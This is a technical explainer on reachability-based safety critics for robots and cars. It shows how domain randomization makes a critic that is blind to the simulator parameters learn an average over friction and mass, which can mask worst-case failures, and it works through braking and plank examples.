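# How domain randomization makes safety critics average over uncertain dynamics, and what guards against the worst case

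## Safety critics, simulator parameters and domain randomization

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates how close a controlled system, such as a car or a walking robot, will come to failure from its current state. When the estimate is too close to failure, a backup controller takes over. Engineers often train the critic in a simulator, because a physical machine would have to crash many times to supply the same data. The simulator needs values for quantities such as friction and mass, which nobody knows exactly for the real machine. Engineers therefore commonly use domain randomization, which redraws the values for each simulated episode. A critic that does not receive these values as input learns an average over them, so a state can have a good average even if some plausible friction value would lead to a crash from it.

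### States, margins and the reachability value

The vocabulary comes from control theory. The state s lists the quantities that describe the system at one moment. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, these are the gap to the obstacle and the car's speed. The action a is what the controller chooses at each time step, which in this example is how hard to brake. The dynamics f give the next state, s′ = f(s, a). A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

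The safety margin l(s) is a signed measure of distance from failure, positive when the state is safe and negative when the system has failed. The states with a negative margin form the failure set. For the car, the margin can be the gap to the obstacle in metres, which becomes negative once the two overlap. One margin can cover several requirements by taking the smallest of their individual margins. In a race-track example, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest of the distance to the track edge and the distances of the car's speed and turning rate from their limits.

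A margin describes only the present. A car twenty metres from a wall at motorway speed has a positive margin and no way of stopping in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) puts this at the root of safety-critical control: actions that violate nothing now can still take a system to states from which it cannot avoid catastrophe. The reachability value accounts for the future as well:

V(s) = max over policies of min over t of l(s_t)

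Each policy, followed indefinitely from s, has a smallest margin along the way, and V is the largest such minimum that any policy can achieve. For the car, the best policy is full braking, and V is the gap that remains when the car has stopped, or a negative number if it cannot stop in time.

A state s is recoverable if some policy can keep the system out of the failure set forever, which is true exactly when V(s) ≥ 0. The recoverable states make up the maximal safe set. On the race track used by Wang and colleagues, this set shrinks inward from the track edge as speed rises, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn.

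Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, scores a policy by the sum of its rewards over time. *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) describes such additive payoffs as unsuitable for reasoning about safety. For the car, a long stretch of uneventful driving can outweigh one collision in the sum. Taking the minimum over time instead makes the collision determine the score.

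### The discounted safety Bellman equation

The reachability value obeys a recursion, that is, an equation linking the value at one state to the value at the next:

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The lowest margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the lowest margin from the next step on. For a system with few state variables, a computer can solve this equation on a grid. It starts with V = l and repeatedly applies the right-hand side until the values stop changing. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six variables. For larger systems, V has to be learned from samples.

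Here the recursion is not a contraction. An update rule is a contraction if applying it to any two candidate functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most some fixed factor below one. Such a rule leaves exactly one function unchanged, called its fixed point, and repeated updates lead there from any starting guess. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) proves that the safety recursion lacks this property, because any constant below the lowest margin is also a fixed point. Suppose no margin in the system is lower than −50 and the starting guess is −100 everywhere. Then min{l(s), −100} is −100 at every state, so the update returns the guess unchanged. A guess of −200 is also returned unchanged, so the two guesses stay 100 apart. A critic that started from either guess would rate every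 state as lost, and no amount of data would correct it.

Fisac and colleagues repaired the defect with a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Their discounted safety Bellman equation is

V(s) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

To see why this is a contraction, take two candidate functions that differ by at most d at any state. Choosing the best action cannot widen the gap, nor can taking the minimum with l(s), which is the same for both. Multiplying by γ reduces the gap to at most γd. The false solutions also disappear. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 10, the guess of −100 becomes 0.1 − 99 = −98.9 after one update and continues to rise with further updates.

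In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues at each step. With probability 1−γ, it ends immediately and only the present margin counts. An episode therefore lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the solution approaches the undiscounted reachability value, and its zero level approaches the true boundary between recoverable and lost states.

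For any γ below 1, the discounted value can be too high but never too low, because l(s) is never smaller than min{l(s), …} and mixing it in can only raise the result. A state from which a crash is unavoidable can therefore receive a positive value if the crash is far enough ahead. Akametalu and colleagues proved the same inequality for a slightly different form of discounting. Setting γ very close to 1 reduces the error but weakens the contraction on which stable training depends. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, identify this tradeoff between stability and accuracy as a drawback of the equation. When they used it to train a baseline critic for a humanoid robot, they raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, propose a different operator that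 keeps the zero level in the correct place. The optimism caused by discounting is present even when every physical parameter is known exactly, so it is separate from any optimism caused by averaging over parameters.

### Temporal-difference learning and safety filters

In practice the critic usually takes the action as a second input. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting as safely as possible afterwards, and V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions. Temporal-difference learning trains such a function from single steps of experience. The simulator supplies a state, an action, the margin and the next state. From these the algorithm computes a target,

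y = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

and moves the old estimate a small part of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (y − Q(s, a))

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. The name refers to the difference between two estimates made one time step apart. Since the target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, news of a crash travels backwards step by step. The states just before the wall receive low values first, then the states before those. Chen and colleagues point out that this can be slow, and that errors in the estimates travel backwards by the same route.

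When the critic is a neural network, training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y over a large store of past transitions. A second network, the actor, learns to propose the safest action, because searching through all possible actions would take too long. Both networks can learn from sampled transitions without the equations of motion. Fisac and colleagues checked the method against analytic and numerical solutions on problems small enough to solve that way, then used it to learn safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

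A safety filter sits between the machine and an ordinary controller that pursues some task. It replaces a proposed action when the trained critic estimates that the action would take the machine out of the safe set. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind, a "last-resort" filter. As long as V(s) > 0, the filter leaves the task controller's actions unchanged. Once V(s) reaches zero, it substitutes the action with the highest Q. In the braking example, the filter does nothing until the last moment at which full braking still avoids the obstacle, and then it applies full braking. A variant tests the proposed action instead of the state and lets it through only if Q(s, a) ≥ 0.

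Such late, abrupt takeovers are unpleasant for a human driver. Oh and colleagues built a smoother filter, which picks the action closest to the driver's own among those that do not reduce the remaining safety value too quickly. They tested it with 83 people in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, where inexperienced drivers often miss the braking point before a hairpin. The filter improved safety and driver satisfaction compared with no assistance.

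The proofs behind safety filters assume an exact value function, but a learned critic only approximates it. Overestimating the value is more dangerous than underestimating it. An underestimate makes the car brake unnecessarily, whereas an overestimate delays the filter until braking can no longer help, so the fallback policy has no useful action left when the estimate turns negative.

### Domain randomization

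So far the dynamics f have been a single known function. A simulator computes them from parameters θ, such as the friction between tyre and road, the mass of the car, and the delay before the brakes respond. The next state is then s′ = f_θ(s, a), so the same gap and speed can be recoverable on dry asphalt but not on ice.

Domain randomization means training across many simulated episodes with θ drawn from a chosen distribution p(θ). Usually, the simulator draws θ at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues review the practice in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*. Engineers randomize the inertia and shape of bodies, friction and contact models, motor efficiency, actuation delays and sensor noise. If the robot relies on a camera, they also randomize colours and lighting.

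They do this because of what roboticists call the reality gap. Every simulator is wrong somewhere, and a learning algorithm will exploit even features that the real world lacks. Friction is a typical problem because it is hard to model. Simulators often underestimate it, so a policy trained in simulation may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Training on many versions of the physics stops the policy from fitting one version too closely. Muratore and colleagues also interpret the practice statistically, with p(θ) representing the engineer's uncertainty about the true system.

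Domain randomization usually trains a policy π to maximize the average of J(π, θ) over parameters θ drawn from p(θ), where J(π, θ) is the policy's expected total reward under θ. The result depends on the probabilities that p(θ) assigns as well as on its range. A value of θ that makes up 1% of the draws gets 1% of the weight, however badly the policy does there. That may be reasonable for a task such as walking quickly or grasping objects. A safety requirement more naturally concerns the margin that a policy can guarantee whichever plausible θ is the true one, which an average does not measure.

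### Fixed uncertainty and per-step noise

Muratore and colleagues call drawing θ only once per episode the most common approach, but add that it lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. They object to redrawing θ at every step for largely practical reasons, since it would greatly increase the variance and would usually mean rebuilding the simulation each time. In their example, stacked cubes change size from one moment to the next and so lose contact or overlap. Engineers who want randomness within an episode apply random forces and torques at each step instead.

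The effects of the two kinds of randomness also accumulate differently. A car on an icy road is on ice for the whole stop, so the friction is constant within the episode, although the engineer is uncertain of its value. Gusts of wind may push the car one way now and the other way a moment later. Over a stop of n time steps, independent disturbances partly cancel, and the spread in the total speed lost grows only with √n. An error in a fixed parameter has the same sign at every step, so its effect grows with n. If the typical error per step is the same in both cases, the fixed parameter produces ten times the spread after 100 steps.

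The recursions differ accordingly. For noise redrawn at every step, the expectation belongs inside the equation. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a version which, without the adversarial disturbance that they also include, reads

V(s) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of E[V(s′)] }

where E averages over the possible next states. Even here the result needs careful reading. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that under random transitions the learned value becomes an expected one, which is of little use for a constraint that must never be broken. They describe an alternative that replaces the margin with a yes-or-no signal for failure, so that the learned value is a probability of failure.

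For a fixed parameter there is a separate equation for each θ, with no expectation in it:

V_θ(s) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a of V_θ(f_θ(s, a)) }

Because the same θ applies at every step, an average over θ must be taken once, outside the recursion, over complete episodes. Fixed but unknown friction also makes the car's past informative, since how it slowed during the last half second is evidence about how it will slow during the next. If the noise were instead independent from step to step, the gap and the speed would contain everything relevant to the car's future.

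A replay buffer that does not record the simulator parameters θ loses the difference between a change in those parameters and random noise. If two transitions have the same state s and action a but different next states, the buffer does not show whether friction differed between the episodes or a gust blew in one of them. A critic that takes only s and a as inputs has to fit both transitions with a single value.

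## What a critic learns when it cannot see the parameter

A critic that doesn't receive friction as an input gives a single value for each state and action. Training with squared error makes that value an average over the possible frictions, weighted by how often each one appears in the data at that state and action. The targets for earlier states then use this average, so the critic evaluates a system whose friction changes at every step, even though friction was constant within each training episode.

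### The mean of the targets

For a transition that the simulator recorded under parameter θ, the training target is

y_θ = (1−γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }, where s′ = f_θ(s, a)

The parameter affects the target only through the next state s′. Let w(θ|s,a) be the share of θ among the recorded transitions at state s and action a. Training looks for the number q that makes the average squared error smallest:

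Σ_θ w(θ|s,a) (q − y_θ)² = (q − m)² + Σ_θ w(θ|s,a) (y_θ − m)²

Here m = Σ_θ w(θ|s,a) y_θ is the weighted mean of the targets. The last sum does not contain q, so the best choice is q = m.

Suppose the margin l(s) is 10 and γ is so close to 1 that discounting hardly matters. Half of the data come from a friction value that leads to a next state worth 4, and half from one that leads to a next state worth 20. The minimum caps the 20 at 10, so the targets are 4 and 10, and the critic learns their average, 7. Because the critic doesn't receive the friction value as input, its mean squared error can't fall below 9.

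Rao and colleagues' equation for random dynamics puts the expectation inside the minimum, which would give min{10, 12} = 10. The mean of the minimums is never larger than the minimum of the mean. Their convergence proof assumes unbiased estimates of the target, but a target computed from one sampled next state has an expected value of 7. An algorithm would need several next states for the same state and action to estimate the 10.

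None of this matters when the state and action fully determine the next state, because then all the targets are the same. Much of the literature assumes this. Of the seven model-free methods that Ganai and colleagues classify in their survey, five handle only deterministic dynamics. Domain randomization breaks the assumption for a critic that cannot see the parameter, even if each simulation is deterministic.

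### The mixed system

Training comes to rest when Q equals its own mean target at every state and action:

Q(s, a) = (1−γ) l(s) + γ Σ_θ w(θ|s,a) min{ l(s), max over a′ of Q(f_θ(s, a), a′) }

This is the safety recursion of a different simulator, which at each step draws θ from w(θ|s,a), moves the system once and discards the draw. If the weights stay fixed, the equation has exactly one solution, because a weighted mean cannot widen the gap between two candidate functions, so the update remains a contraction.

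Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved the corresponding result for ordinary sums of rewards in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. They showed that one-step temporal-difference learning converges to the solution of a system of equations that weights each hidden state by its probability given the observation. Q-learning, which takes a maximum over actions, does the same if a fixed policy that tries every action collects the data. In domain randomization, the hidden state is the pair (s, θ) and the observation is s. The contraction argument above extends their result to the safety recursion, but this extension is not a published theorem.

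*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) calls the mixed system the "effective MDP". A Markov decision process (MDP) is a system whose next state depends only on the current state and action. The paper's example is a T-shaped maze in which the colour of the starting square indicates whether the reward lies up or down at the junction. The reward stays in the same place for the whole episode, but the agent observes only the colour of its current square. In the effective MDP, going up from the junction reaches the reward half the time, whereas in the real maze it always does after one starting colour and never after the other.

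In the safety version, the fixed point can be higher than the expected lowest margin in the mixed system. This is because the recursion takes the minimum of l(s) and a next-state value that is already a mean, and averaging before taking a minimum can raise the result but never lower it.

The maximum over actions has the opposite effect and lowers the critic's value, because one action has to serve every parameter. If steering left is worth 4 on a dry road and −4 on ice, and steering right is worth −4 and 4, each action averages 0. A driver who knew the friction could get 4 on either surface. The value of 0 is appropriate for a controller that, like the critic, does not know the friction.

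### Outcomes of whole episodes

A critic can also learn from complete episodes, an approach known as Monte Carlo estimation. The algorithm waits until the episode ends and uses the lowest margin that actually occurred as the target. Regression again returns a mean, but each target now comes from a run with a single θ:

Q(s, a) = Σ_θ w(θ|s,a) Q_θ^π(s, a)

where Q_θ^π is the value that the data-collecting policy π achieves when θ stays fixed. Allen and colleagues derive this formula for sums of rewards, and the same argument holds for any outcome computed from a whole episode. It is also closer to the usual objective of domain randomization, which *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the average return over a family of MDPs.

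An invented example shows how far the two averages can differ. A robot crosses three planks, one per step, and has no choice of action. In half of the episodes the planks are wet and it slips on every one, and in the other half they are dry and it never slips. The margin is +1 while the robot is on its feet and −1 once it has fallen. The state is the plank number and the number of slips so far.

Suppose the robot falls only after three slips, and half of the data at every state are wet. In the mixed system, the chance of three slips in a row is 1/8, so a critic trained on one-step targets gives the first plank a value of 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75. In real episodes, the robot falls half the time, so the average is 0. If one slip causes a fall, the robot survives in the mixed system only when all three draws are dry, which has probability 1/8. The one-step value is then −0.75, while the average over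 real episodes is still 0.

Redrawing the parameter makes the critic underestimate the risk of failures that occur only when the parameter stays bad, such as failures during a long stop on ice. It also makes the critic overestimate the risk of failures that need only one bad moment.

Both averages combine the parameters in a weighted sum; the minimum in the safety recursion is over time, not over θ. In both versions of the example, the worst-case value is −1 because wet planks always lead to a fall. If a parameter with a 1% share of the data has a value of −1 and all the others have +1, the mean is 0.98. The mixed system can also be worse than every fixed parameter. If the robot fell only when it slipped on some planks and not on others, wet and dry episodes would both be safe, but the mixed system would fail three times in four. The one-step value is therefore neither an upper nor a lower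 bound on the worst-case value.

One-step learning can also discard information that an earlier state contained. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) gives an example in which an agent goes from Left or Right into darkness, where there is either a treasure or a tiger. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true values are 9 for Left and 0 for Right. One-step learning gives both 4.5, because both lead to the same observation, whose value is the average of the two cases. A safety critic would make the same error if a car that had just skidded on ice returned to a speed and gap that are also common on dry roads. The target for the skid would then include the next state's value, which averages over icy and dry roads.

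Many algorithms blend short and long targets with a setting λ, where 0 means one step and 1 means the whole episode. Allen and colleagues use the difference between estimates at two values of λ as a test for hidden information. They prove that the difference is zero in every MDP and almost always nonzero in a broad class of partially observable systems.

Chen and colleagues use long targets for another reason, which is that information about distant violations spreads unreliably. Setting λ = 0.99 gave them nearly optimal safety values on all their tasks. If Allen and colleagues' analysis carries over to safety values, a λ this high also moves a critic that cannot see the parameter away from the mixed system and towards the average over fixed parameters.

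### How the data determine the weights

Both averages depend on w(θ|s,a), which is usually different from the distribution p(θ) that the engineer chose. Let n_θ(s,a) be the expected number of times that an episode under θ passes through state s with action a. If training samples uniformly from the stored transitions, then

w(θ|s,a) = p(θ) n_θ(s,a) / Σ_θ′ p(θ′) n_θ′(s,a)

This is Bayes' rule applied to the contents of the buffer. Allen and colleagues use weights of the same form but discount later visits.

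Su and Petrik (2024), in *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming*, face the same issue in seeking one policy with the best average return over several possible models. The simplest method averages the models' transition probabilities. A better one, called WSU, keeps a separate value for each model but weights those values by the models' initial probabilities. Su and Petrik object that this ignores the evidence that being in a state gives about which model is true. Their algorithm updates the joint probability of model and state at each step, and they prove that it never does worse than WSU.

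The plank example shows how much the weights can change the result. The table gives the one-step critic's value at the first plank under three ways of collecting data. Each reset is equally likely to be wet or dry, and when episodes can start from any state, each state is equally likely.

| Data collection | Three slips cause a fall | One slip causes a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps from every state | 0.75 | −0.75 |
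| Full episodes from every state | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Full episodes from the first plank only | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case value, for comparison | −1 | −1 |

The simulator and p(θ) are the same throughout, but how much can be inferred about θ from the state changes. In the version with three slips, when all episodes start at the first plank, a robot that reaches the second plank with one slip must be on wet planks. All the data at that state therefore come from wet planks, and the critic correctly gives it −1. Resets scattered over all states weaken this link between the state and θ, because they also place robots on dry planks in states that normally only wet episodes reach. The value at the first plank then rises from 0 to 0.50, or to 0.75 if every episode lasts only one step.

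When every episode starts at the first plank, the one-step and whole-episode averages agree at every state. Allen and colleagues' test would correctly find no hidden information, since each state contains everything in the data that helps to predict the next one. Even so, the critic's value at the first plank is 0, which is exactly correct as an average but does not reveal the value of −1 under the worst parameter.

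When episodes end at failure, the critic's average gives too much weight to the safer dynamics. In the version where one slip causes a fall, wet episodes end at once and dry ones continue. With full episodes from every plank, half of the resets at the third plank are wet but only a quarter of the data there are, so its value is 0.50 instead of 0. If episodes start only at the first plank, the third plank has no wet data and its value is +1, so a filter would give no warning if someone put the robot down there on wet planks.

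The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A car takes longer to stop on ice, so each icy episode that avoids a crash adds more low-speed transitions. These transitions give ice more weight in the critic's average and lower its values at low speed.

What the critic learns also depends on the policy that collects the data. In a fully observed system, Q-learning reaches the same answer under any exploring policy that tries every action in every state often enough. Singh and colleagues point out that no algorithm can do this when part of the state is hidden, because the exploring policy affects how the hidden states are weighted. Two teams with the same simulator and the same p(θ) can therefore train different critics. If the exploring policy receives θ, its actions also carry information about θ. For example, if it brakes early mainly on ice, the data for early braking come mostly from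 ice.

### Inputs that restore the information

If the critic takes θ as an input, it can learn a different value for each parameter. All transitions at a given (s, a, θ) share the same dynamics, so the weight of that θ is 1 and the mixed recursion reduces to the separate recursion for each θ.

A history of recent states and actions restores some of the missing information about θ by concentrating the weights w(θ|history, a) on fewer values of θ. *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) proves that Q-learning on a fixed window of past observations and actions converges to the values of an approximate model built from such windows. The critic still averages over whatever the window leaves uncertain, and it has no history to use at the start of an episode.

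A larger network still learns the mean, because the mean is the correct solution of the regression problem. More capacity brings q closer to m, and more data of the same kind makes the estimate of m more precise, but neither changes the spread of the targets around m, which remains as training error.

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, separates the effect of a hidden variable from that of limited capacity. In a small linear system, a variable that the learner cannot observe affects one that it can. The critic is a quadratic function, which can represent the true values exactly, but one-step learning gives it a curvature of 16.7, while the true average value given the observation has a curvature of 1.11. This error skews the policy's updates, and when the expected update reaches zero, the policy's cost is 35% above that of the best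 policy it could represent.

In Gözel's deep-learning experiments, looking further ahead before relying on the critic's own estimates helped, but adding memory did not, and the choice of architecture did not matter. Gözel does not conclude that memory is useless in general, but the result shows that a network given the history does not necessarily learn to use it well. The hidden variable in this system changes over time and the costs are sums, so the size of the error does not carry over to safety critics with a fixed parameter.

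### Two critics for walking robots

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that runs a four-legged robot at up to 3.1 m/s among obstacles. One policy runs fast, and a recovery policy takes over when a learned value indicates that the fast policy is close to failing. This is a reach-avoid value, so it also requires the robot to reach its goal. While training the fast policy, the researchers drew the friction factor between 0.4 and 1.1, changed the mass of the robot's body by up to 1.5 kg in either direction, applied random torques, and shifted the joint-position readings.

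The value network receives none of these quantities. Its inputs are the body's linear and angular velocity, the position of the goal, and the distances to obstacles along 11 rays. Training minimizes a squared error against one-step targets, using 200,000 episodes of the fast policy. There is no maximum over actions because the network evaluates only that policy. He et al. do not state whether friction and mass still varied in those episodes. If they did, the derivation above applies and the network learned a mixed value; otherwise, it learned the value for a single simulator setting.

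They considered inferring the dynamics from recent motion but decided against it, because such methods need an internal summary of the past, which they found hard to combine with the value network. Switching between policies could also produce summaries unlike those in the training data.

With the sign reversed so that positive is safe, the recovery policy takes over when the critic's value drops to 0.05, on a scale from about −1 to 1. If a share w of the plausible next states leads to certain collision and the rest to certain success, the mean value is about 1 − 2w, so recovery starts only when w reaches 47.5%.

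The complete system still reduced collisions in simulation from 21.7% of episodes to 5.7%. The real robot crossed icy snow and carried 12 kg, eight times the largest added mass in training. But the simulated rates pool all test episodes, so they do not show how the network performs at the lowest friction. The outdoor trials test the policies at least as much as the value network.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train their critic on yes-or-no outcomes from recorded episodes instead of one-step targets. The critic estimates the probability that a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next H steps without a terminal event such as a fall. Their tests favour H = 25, or half a second, although their list of settings gives H = 5. They randomize masses, inertias, joint and actuator properties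 and contact parameters, along with sensor noise, delays and pushes. The main critic receives only the state and the action, and they describe it as "absorbing the effective dynamics (including randomization)".

The main part of their training loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. Like squared error, it is smallest when the prediction equals the mean label. Since each label comes from one episode, this mean averages over parameters that stay fixed within the H-step window, and is not the value of a mixed system.

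Ju and colleagues shift this average towards caution by drawing 80% of each training batch from a separate store of unsafe transitions. Suppose that 5% of all recorded transitions are unsafe. Sampling at 80% multiplies the odds of an unsafe label by 76, so the critic would predict a failure probability of about 61% for a state from which 2% of the recorded runs fail. This calculation leaves out the other terms of the loss and the reduced weight that they give to failures further ahead. This shift depends on recorded failures, so it has no effect at a state where a dangerous parameter never came up.

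Ju and colleagues also train five critics and average the most pessimistic of their predictions, partly to account for the randomized parameters. But all five learn from the same mixed data, and with enough of it they would converge to the same mean. Their disagreement measures how well the data determine that mean, not how much the outcome varies with mass or friction.

In tests with random pushes on flat ground, the critic predicted falls 30 steps ahead on average, compared with 12 for an earlier fall predictor called SafeFall. It classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe, compared with 17% for SafeFall. Under pushes and unfamiliar terrain, it also did better than a variant that predicted the next state with one nominal simulator and sometimes raised false alarms because that simulator was wrong. Averaging over many parameters can therefore work better than relying on a single incorrect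 one. The tests varied the pushes, the terrain and the noise in the actions, but there are no separate results for particular masses or friction values.

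## How a positive average can cover parameters that fail

A car's averaged value can be positive even though the car would crash on almost a fifth of the road surfaces in the training data. Braking is a convenient example because it has one unknown parameter and a formula simple enough to average by hand.

### A car braking on an unknown surface

The car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brakes fully 50 m before a stationary obstacle. The friction coefficient μ, which is the largest braking force divided by the car's weight, stays constant during the stop. The engineer doesn't know μ and treats every value from 0.3 to 0.9 as equally likely. With g = 9.81 m/s², the car stops after v²/(2μg) metres. The gap shrinks until the car stands still, so the lowest margin of the run is the final gap:

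50 − v²/(2μg) = 50 − 20.39/μ

At μ = 0.9 the car stops after 22.7 m, with 27.3 m to spare. At μ = 0.3 it would need 68.0 m, so the worst-case value is −18.0 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. The car crashes at any μ below 0.41, which covers 18% of the range. The discount factor γ is close enough to 1 to ignore.

The mean of 1/μ over fixed frictions is ln(0.9/0.3)/0.6 = 1.831, so the mean stopping distance is 37.3 m and the averaged value is +12.7 m.

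If the friction instead changes at every short time step, the draws average out during the stop, and the car slows down almost as if μ were 0.6 throughout. It stops after 34.0 m, which gives a value of +16.0 m. This is higher than the average when friction stays constant during each stop, because low friction lengthens the stop more than high friction shortens it. Going from 0.6 to 0.3 adds 34.0 m, whereas going from 0.6 to 0.9 removes only 11.3 m.

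Suppose a last-resort filter lets the car continue at 20 m/s until the value reaches zero and then brakes fully. The table shows where the filter would start to brake.

| Value used by the filter | Value at 50 m | Gap when braking starts | Share of frictions that then crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction redrawn at every step | +16.0 m | 34.0 m | 50% |
| Average over fixed frictions | +12.7 m | 37.3 m | 41% |
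| Worst case | −18.0 m | 68.0 m | 0% |

A higher threshold helps, but no single threshold suits every speed. To be safe at μ = 0.3, the filter must start braking when the fixed-friction average is +7.7 m at 10 m/s, +30.6 m at 20 m/s and +68.9 m at 30 m/s. A threshold of 68.9 m would make a car at 10 m/s brake 78 m before the obstacle, although 17 m is enough even at μ = 0.3.

The averages also depend on how the simulator records a crash. A margin of −18.0 m means the car needed another 18 m to stop, which a simulator can measure only if it lets the car pass through the obstacle. If the simulator instead ends the episode on contact and records a margin barely below zero, the fixed-friction average at 50 m rises to +14.1 m. At 20 m/s, that average stays positive until the gap shrinks to close to 22.7 m, below which the car crashes even at the highest friction in the range.

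### Which data give which average

The weights derived in the previous section determine which of the two averages a parameter-blind critic learns. Suppose first that every training episode starts at 50 m and 20 m/s and the car always brakes fully. After 10 m, a car on the most slippery surface is still doing 18.5 m/s, while a car on the best surface has slowed to 14.9 m/s. Each combination of gap and speed after the start therefore corresponds to exactly one friction value. The critic learns the correct value at those later states, −18.0 m for the car at 18.5 m/s, and averages only at the start, where it learns +12.7 m. The correct later values don't help the car on the most slippery surface, because it has been braking fully since the start.

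Now suppose the simulator places the car at a random gap and speed, draws a new friction, simulates one short step and resets. Gap, speed and braking force then carry no information about μ, so every state has the same uniform mix of frictions and the critic learns the redrawn version. It assigns the car at 40 m and 18.5 m/s a value of +11.0 m, even if that car is on a surface where it will overshoot by 18 m. Most real training data fall between these cases. Varied braking also weakens the link between speed and friction, because a car that has slowed only a little may have braked hard on ice or gently on dry asphalt.

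Redrawing the friction at every step also makes crashes nearly disappear. The car takes about 34 steps of 0.1 s to stop, and independent draws give the stopping distance a standard deviation of about 2 m, compared with 12 m when the friction is fixed. With redrawn friction, a crash from 50 m would be about eight standard deviations from the mean, whereas it happens in 18% of episodes with fixed friction.

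Some methods redraw the parameter on purpose. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) treats the number of simulation steps between draws as a setting to tune. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) describes earlier methods that take an expectation over possible dynamics at every transition. Such methods usually assume rectangularity, which means that the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the uncertainty at all others. This assumption simplifies the recursion, but it doesn't hold when friction stays fixed during the stop.

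### What a positive average can establish

An average does limit the share of failing parameters if there is a known upper limit M on the margin. A crash has a margin below zero, so it falls short of M by more than M. The average shortfall over all parameters is M minus the average margin. The unsafe share times M therefore can't exceed this average shortfall, which gives

unsafe share ≤ 1 − (average / M)

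This is a form of Markov's inequality. In the braking example, M is 27.3 m and the average is 12.7 m, so at most 54% of the frictions can lead to a crash. The true share is 18%, but M and the average alone don't justify a limit below 54%, because the average would be the same if 46% of the draws had a margin of 27.3 m and the other 54% had a margin just below zero.

The limit is usually too loose for a safety filter. The average would have to be at least 27.1 m to bring the limit down to 1%, and that is almost the margin on the best surface. A last-resort filter takes over at an average of zero, where the limit is 100% and doesn't rule out any failure rate. If the engineer doesn't know the best possible margin and uses the initial gap of 50 m for M, the limit in the example rises to 75%.

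The inequality also requires the average over fixed parameters. In the plank example from the previous section, where the robot falls after three slips, the redrawn value is 0.75 and the largest margin is 1. With these numbers, the formula would give an unsafe share of at most 25%, but the robot falls in half of the real episodes.

### Critics that estimate the probability of safety

A critic trained on yes-or-no outcomes instead estimates the share of episodes that stay safe, which is 0.82 for the car at 50 m. This number is easier to interpret than an average margin because a large margin on dry asphalt can't offset a crash on ice.

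In principle, a filter could require a safety probability of exactly 1. Failures could then occur only on a set of parameters with zero probability, such as a single friction value. In the braking example, even that is impossible, because the margin changes continuously with friction. If the car overshoots at one value in the range, it also overshoots at nearby values, and together these have a positive probability.

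A learned critic can't reliably distinguish 1 from 0.999. If every label at a state is 1, an output of 0.999 adds only one millionth to the squared error. The number of episodes sets another limit. *Constrained Optimal Synthesis and Robustness Analysis by Randomized Algorithms* (2008) gives a formula for how many parameter values to draw at random:

N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1−ε))

With this many draws, we can be confident at level 1−δ that at most a share ε of the parameter distribution gives a value worse than the worst one drawn. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, N is 2,995. If that many braking runs from one starting state all avoid a crash, we can be 95% confident that the probability of safety from that state is at least 0.999. As ε approaches zero, N grows without limit.

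Training can make rare failures even harder to learn. Ju and colleagues point out that a policy fails less often as it improves, so recent data consist mostly of safe episodes. A critic trained on these data can forget failures it had learned to recognise, which is why they keep a separate store of unsafe transitions.

The extra gap needed to raise the safety probability from 0.999 to 1 depends on which parameters make up the last thousandth. With μ uniform between 0.3 and 0.9, a car at 20 m/s needs a gap of 67.8 m for a safety probability of 0.999 and 68.0 m for a probability of 1, a difference of 14 cm. If one episode in a thousand instead takes place on ice with μ = 0.1, a gap of 68 m still gives a safety probability of 0.999, but the car needs 204 m to be safe in every episode.

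### How the range and the density change the result

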